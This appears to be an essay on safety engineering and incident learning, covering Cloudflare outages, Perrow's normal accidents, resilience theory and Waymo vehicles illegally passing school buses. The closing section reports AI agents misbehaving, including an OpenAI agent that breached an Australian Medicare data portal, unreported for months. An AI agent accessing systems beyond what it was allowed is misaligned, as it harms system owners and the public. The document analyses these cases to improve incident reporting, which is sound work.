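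Both companies had a reason to hurry, because attackers can break into unprotected machines while an update is on trial. Suppose that attackers break into 5 unprotected machines an hour in the fleet of 10,000, and that 1 security update in 200 crashes every machine within minutes. Immediate release then crashes an average of 50 machines per update. A one-day trial almost eliminates the crashes but lets attackers into about 119 machines. A one-hour trial leads to about 5 break-ins and an average of half a crashed machine. These numbers are invented, and the comparison treats a crash and a break-in as equally bad. A short trial is a good compromise because a defect that affects every machine at once tends to appear quickly, as CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's did.

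Cloudflare's efforts to make its changes safer led to another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic task for removing internet addresses that customers no longer wanted to route through the company. Because of a bug, the task requested the list of all addresses that customers routed through Cloudflare, instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them. It worked through the list gradually, so it had withdrawn only about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Restoring them took over four hours more, partly because some customers had also lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's services.

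Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. The task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute, so a breaker set to trip at 50 withdrawals in ten minutes (a hypothetical threshold) would have stopped it in under three minutes, without anyone needing to foresee the bug. The breaker would sometimes block a legitimate bulk change, which a person would then have to approve.

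Cloudflare (2026) reports that, with its programme complete, it releases configuration changes gradually and its software keeps the last working file if it cannot read a new one. It has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and each change goes to non-paying customers first. The company expects that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, since the software would probably fail early in the release.

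### Perrow and the high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few substitutes. Complexity lets small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets the combination spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

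Safety devices can make this worse, since they are also parts that can interact. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and adding ten safety devices creates another 1,045 pairs. Perrow also argued that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict procedures, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

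Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that run hazardous operations with few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They found that authority could shift with the situation. A carrier follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger on the flight deck can stop the landings. The crews also trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. If these findings are right, an organisation can combine strict procedures with local freedom.

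The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. The organisations in charge of the weapons had many of the features that the Berkeley group admired, yet he found a series of close calls, some involving the safety systems. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson and colleagues, criticises both camps. It argues that air traffic control is not tightly coupled, because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and spaced aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct errors. The successes that the Berkeley group studied therefore suggest that designers can loosen the coupling, but they do not refute Perrow's claim about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

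Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in some systems is almost impossible to test. His theory does not say when an accident will happen, so a long record without one does not contradict it, and he offered no measurement that would settle whether a given system is one of them. His two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, are still useful for comparing designs, whether or not accidents are inevitable. For example, Cloudflare's instant configuration updates coupled every data centre to one file, and its staged releases loosen that coupling.

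### Graceful extensibility and its evidence

In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), the resilience engineering researcher David Woods argues that every team, machine or organisation can handle only a limited range of situations, and that surprises will sooner or later push it to the edge of that range. Some systems collapse suddenly at that point, but others can extend their range, a capacity Woods calls graceful extensibility. It depends on noticing when they are near their limit and on getting help from neighbouring units, which may have to sacrifice some of their own goals. Waymo's helpers had too little of this capacity in the San Francisco outage.

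The usual evidence is emergencies that ended well. *Defining Resilience* (Pierobon, 2021) describes two. In 2010 an engine on Qantas flight 32 broke apart and damaged so many systems that the crew could not carry out some checklist actions. They worked out what still functioned and landed the aircraft. In 2009, after a bird strike, the crew of US Airways flight 1549 had about two minutes. They picked out the useful part of a checklist and ditched in the Hudson River. Both crews went beyond their procedures, as Woods's theory requires.

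We cannot tell from these stories which preparations made the difference, because people selected them for their outcomes. The crew of Air France 447 also faced a surprise, and they lost control of an aircraft with far less damage. In the NASA review of voluntary reports, crews seldom handled emergencies well when they had no checklist for them, so the two famous crews may have been exceptional. In an interview with Pierobon, aviation researcher Shawn Pruchnicki asked how anyone can train a person to anticipate or monitor better.

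Organisations can try to measure resilience with questionnaires such as Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid, which asks staff to rate how well their organisation responds, monitors, learns and anticipates. These ratings record opinions, and they would count as a measure of resilience only if they predicted how well organisations handle later surprises.

Exercises provide better evidence because an organisation can increase the workload without warning and record when performance begins to fall, how steeply it falls and how soon help arrives. In April 2026 more than 200 Cloudflare employees practised using backup access to essential tools, which the company needs whenever an outage locks out its engineers, whatever the cause. A drill like this tests only one backup. To find out whether training makes teams better at handling surprises in general, researchers would have to train some teams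 and not others, then test them all on problems the training didn't cover.

Engineers can design and measure specific reserves, such as spare staff, backup access or a controller that pulls up an aircraft. There is much less evidence that resilience is a general quality that carries over from one surprise to the next.

### Autonomous systems that react to the unpredicted

People sometimes respond well to events they have never experienced. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, whose team includes the computer scientist David Harel, begin with motorists in Japan who met the tsunami of 2011 on the road, made U-turns and drove away. They propose giving autonomous systems similar abilities, including these:

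- General rules. A system might slow down when it cannot understand what is happening, or get away when it senses danger. Designers would define separately what counts as danger and what "getting away" means for each machine.
- Probing. A factory vehicle could nudge an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box.
- Reflection. The system could notice that it has tried the same action before without success.
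- Imitation. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue could infer that its lane is closed and join the queue.
- Help. The system could ask for assistance, and allow bystanders or a control centre to intervene when it does not know that it needs any.

Imitating nearby traffic might have helped the Waymo vehicles that drove into closed freeway lanes. It would fail where most of that traffic runs the same software, since the vehicles could all follow each other into the closure.

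The general rules depend on the system recognising when it does not understand a situation, and monitors for unusual inputs have only partly solved that problem. Marron and colleagues also want systems to have common knowledge about the world, such as how fast people walk. A language model could now supply much of this, but the models that rated automotive hazards for *SAFARI* were poor at assessing danger in a specific scene. The proposals came from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop. Marron and colleagues call the list preliminary and do not test whether the proposals improve a system's response to surprises.

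A cautious rule can also be wrong for the situation. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after most collisions, but here the vehicle first needed to find out where the pedestrian was.

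### The cost of precaution

Stopping shifts some of the risk to other people. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of them vehicles that got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively shown that the interference harmed a person, but it delayed the crews and took up their attention. So a vehicle that halts to avoid a small risk of a crash can increase the total risk. Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of safety concentrate on crashes and leave out such losses.

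Even if each vehicle rarely stops, the effect across a fleet can be large. Suppose vehicles make 500,000 trips a week, and on 1 trip in 1,000 a vehicle stops for five minutes because it cannot interpret the scene. That makes 500 stops and about 42 hours of blocked road a week, which might be acceptable if spread across several cities. But such scenes occur together, during parades, floods and power cuts, so many of the stops would happen in the same streets on the same day. Koopman and Widen mention a concert that overloaded the mobile network and stranded robotaxis on a street that had nothing to do with the concert.

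A developer can reduce this harm by making the response proportionate. The vehicle could slow down first, then leave the junction, and stop in a traffic lane only if moving would be more dangerous. The company could also limit how many vehicles may stand still in one district, and keep others from entering once that number is reached. This limit works regardless of why the vehicles have stopped, and it keeps some streets open for fire engines.

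## Learning from incidents

A speed limit or a cap on stalled vehicles reduces the harm from an unforeseen failure, but the same failure can happen again. A developer who learns from the first occurrence can turn it into an expected failure. Rocket makers did this launch by launch, and their failure rates fell. Learning from an incident has six steps, and any of them can go wrong.

### From a surprise to a planned response

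Suppose the delivery vehicle nearly hits the two people carrying a mirror over the crossing.

| Step | What should happen | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer learns of the near-collision | The two people jump aside, and the vehicle logs an ordinary trip |
| Report | Whoever knows about it tells the engineers | A contractor who saw the video fears blame and keeps quiet |
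| Find the mechanism | Engineers work out that the camera saw a reflection and the laser pulses never came back | They write "camera error" and close the case |
| Generalise | They look for other objects that could fool both sensors, such as a polished tanker | They add wardrobe mirrors to the tests and nothing else |
| Change the system | The vehicle now stops when the scanner gets no return from the road ahead | Vehicles also stop at puddles, so somebody weakens the rule |
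| Check | Engineers stage crossings with reflective objects they did not use while writing the rule | They wait to see whether it happens again |

Waiting to see whether the failure recurs is a poor check because it is so rare. If a vehicle meets such a mirror once in 10 million trips, the developer needs 30 million trips without a recurrence to be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the change helped at all.

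Generalising from an incident takes the most judgement. Flight Safety Foundation's *Mechanism of Operational Resilience* (2022) describes each past event as a single data point that will not repeat exactly, so people have to pool events from different settings to learn much. Asking which assumption an event disproved helps people generalise from it. The mirror incident disproved the assumption that the camera and the scanner would not fail together, and the developer may have relied on that assumption in many places that don't involve mirrors.

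### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose, for illustration, that driverless vehicles wrongly pass a stopped school bus 200 times for every child they hit. A developer who investigates only injuries will typically miss about 200 chances to find the problem before a child is hit. Koopman argues that because "getting lucky doesn't scale", a potentially severe event is a safety issue even if nobody is hurt.

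The aviation industry has long collected reports of near misses. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Without such protection, people have good reason to keep quiet about a mistake that nobody else noticed.

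The Flight Safety Foundation wants airlines to learn from ordinary flights as well as from incidents. One of its examples is an airport where the terrain causes sudden changes of wind on the final approach whenever the wind is from the north. Crews who have experienced this can tell others before it causes an incident, and those crews can then carry extra fuel or prepare to break off the landing.

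The number of reports is a bad measure of danger. If staff report 10 per cent of 1,000 near misses one year and 20 per cent of 800 the next, the reports rise from 100 to 160 while the near misses fall by a fifth. If a manager rewards low numbers of reports, staff will mostly respond by reporting less.

Automated vehicles record far more than any pilot could, and fear of blame does not affect what they record. But when the software misclassifies a scene, it does not mark the recording as a mistake. If it classifies a bus's red lights as off when they are on, the log shows a vehicle correctly passing a parked bus. Finding such cases requires a second source of information, such as a camera on the bus.

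### Safety performance indicators

Before release, a developer usually writes a safety argument, a set of claims about why the system is safe enough, with evidence for each. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for developers to keep testing these claims while the system is in use. They do this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. If a measurement crosses its threshold, a claim in the argument is probably false, and the developer has to respond even if nobody has been hurt.

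A crash rate, by contrast, can stay low while one of the claims is false, as Waymo's did when its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes.

Suppose a developer claims that its vehicles start moving before a school bus has withdrawn its stop arm in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. (The numbers here are invented.) The fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, and the developer counts violations over four weeks.

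- Encounters in four weeks: 4 × 5,000 = 20,000.
- Violations if the claim is only just true: 20,000 ÷ 10,000 = 2 on average.
- Threshold: 6 violations. If the claim is just true, chance alone produces 6 or more in under 2 per cent of four-week periods.
- Violations if an update raises the rate to 1 in 2,000: 10 on average, with about a 93 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within four weeks.

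A threshold of 3 would catch the bad update sooner, but it would also raise an alarm in about a third of the periods in which the claim was only just true. Claims that something never happens are simpler, since one clear counterexample disproves them.

The indicator needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations. When NHTSA investigated Waymo in December 2025, it asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident, which would show whether the company's own monitoring was finding them.

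Indicators test only claims that somebody wrote down. They can quickly reveal that a capability was overestimated, but an unforeseen failure may not affect any of them.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus stopped with its stop arm extended. Between 2014 and 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to NHTSA figures in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

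In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traces the problem to an old software feature that keeps vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a new method of predicting what other road users will do. The new method was part of a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the vehicle drove on. This was an unforeseen failure if nobody at Waymo had analysed the feature and the prediction method together.

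The timeline below also draws on the Austin school district's account in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* and on WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring records the first event that the company later attributes to the defect |
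| September | A television station in Atlanta shows a Waymo vehicle driving around a school bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation because of media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected vehicles |
| 20 November | The Austin district complains of five violations since 5 November |
| Early December | The district lends Waymo seven buses for tests |
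| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already have the update |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Waymo vehicles commit further violations in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo vehicle passes a bus after a remote helper wrongly tells it that the signals are off |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo went from the first event to an update in about six weeks, which is fast for a recall. Some of the five November violations may have involved vehicles that did not have the update yet, but that cannot explain the later ones.

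The district had asked Waymo to stop driving for more than eight hours each school day, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were enough (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The following spring, by contrast, it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix for closed lanes.

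The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, offered his buses and a parking lot instead. Waymo brought two cars, and his staff spent four hours doing whatever its engineers asked. Waymo called the session a collaborative collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh counted two or three more violations afterwards.

Such a test could help a vehicle recognise a bus's signals, but the recall concerned a different defect, in which vehicles stopped for the bus and then wrongly gave priority to getting out of its way. The remote helper's wrong answer caused the January case. The recalled release may not account for every earlier case either, because it was not widely in use until mid-September. Austin's count starts in August 2025, and Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May. Several different failures probably led vehicles to pass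 school buses, and each needed its own remedy.

The November 2026 recall over police hand signals, which Rivers reported, suggests a missed chance to generalise. The causes may differ, but an engineer who had asked in 2025 what else a vehicle must wait for would probably have listed police hand signals.

### Did the fix work?

NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. In its recall query, it will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

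Most incidents came after the update, but that period is much longer than the one before it, so this does not show that incidents became more frequent. If, for example, there were 10 incidents in the three months before the update and 15 in the twelve months after, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 60 per cent. NHTSA keeps the total count confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates, but they do know that incidents continued after the update.

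Austin's figures are public, but they are too small to show whether Waymo's update reduced violations. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks up to 20 November, and five more in about five school weeks up to mid-January. At the earlier rate, it would have counted about seven in those five weeks, with a more than one-in-four chance of counting five or fewer. The figures are therefore consistent both with an update that had no effect and with one that halved the rate. They also aren't adjusted for how many school buses Waymo's vehicles met, which may have changed.

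Waymo replied in November 2026 that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It also said that it would answer NHTSA's questions and that it supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

The lack of citations is useful evidence because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and about 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the query. If violations had continued at one a week, the chance of none in 20 weeks would be about 1 in 500 million. If the district kept issuing citations as before and Waymo's statement is complete, something the company changed after January probably worked, whether or not the November update did. However, citations cover only the violations that cameras and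 police catch, which may be very few in cities without bus cameras.

Assistant police chief Travis Pickford of the Austin district compared Waymo with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations, only 24 of them to Waymo, but about 98 per cent of the people who got one in the first semester did not get a second. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. But a person who gets a $300 ticket usually knows why they drove past the bus, whereas engineers may have to work out why an automated car did.

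### Why retraining may not remove a behaviour

In ordinary software, an engineer can find the rule that causes a behaviour and delete it. A neural network usually has no such rule, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that training adjusts together. Engineers change the behaviour indirectly by adding examples of what the network should do.

This can go wrong in several ways. The network may learn something peculiar to the new examples, such as the bus being in a parking lot, and behave as before on the street. Older examples may also counteract the new ones, because driving around a stopped bus is usually right if it is a city bus or an empty school bus with its lights off. And if the engineers give the new examples a lot of weight, vehicles may start waiting behind every parked bus.

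Whether any of this happened at Waymo is conjecture. Koopman cites the Austin tests, which Marshall covered for *Wired* in March 2026, as a case in which training on a known problem did not fix it. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to drive from examples, rather than a series of separately designed stages. This approach may make it easier to get sophisticated behaviour but harder to remove bad behaviour. Koopman calls this explanation speculation and writes that the question is still open. Waymo described the original defect as a matter of conflicting priorities and has not publicly blamed retraining for the later incidents.

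Besides retraining the network, developers can add a separate rule that keeps the vehicle stationary while any sensor detects an extended stop arm, even if the network outputs a command to move. The rule would work even if nobody understood why the network produced that command, but only when a sensor detects the arm.

### Incidents with AI agents

Incident reporting is much less developed for AI agents than for aircraft or cars. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Other developers can use these reports to check whether their own agents do the same. But the count of 19, like the count of violations in Austin, has no denominator, so it does not show how often agents misbehave. It also does not show how many cases OpenAI missed.

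News of an incident can be slow to reach the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For at least two months, the portal's operators could not look for the weakness or check whether anything else had used it.

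The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting incidents in two American states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia. The reports go to state authorities, not to the owner of a system that an agent has broken into. California also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly as an event that causes death or injury or makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A breach with minor effects would probably fall outside that definition, as would most near misses, even though developers can learn from near misses before anyone is hurt.

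A short deadline may also lead a developer to report the wrong mechanism, because after 72 hours its engineers may know what an agent did but not why. Aviation investigators avoid this by publishing preliminary facts first and the cause much later. The NTSB did the same with the January school-bus case, releasing an account of the events in March but leaving the probable cause open. AI developers could likewise send a short notice to the regulator and the affected party within days, then a full analysis once they have tested their explanation.
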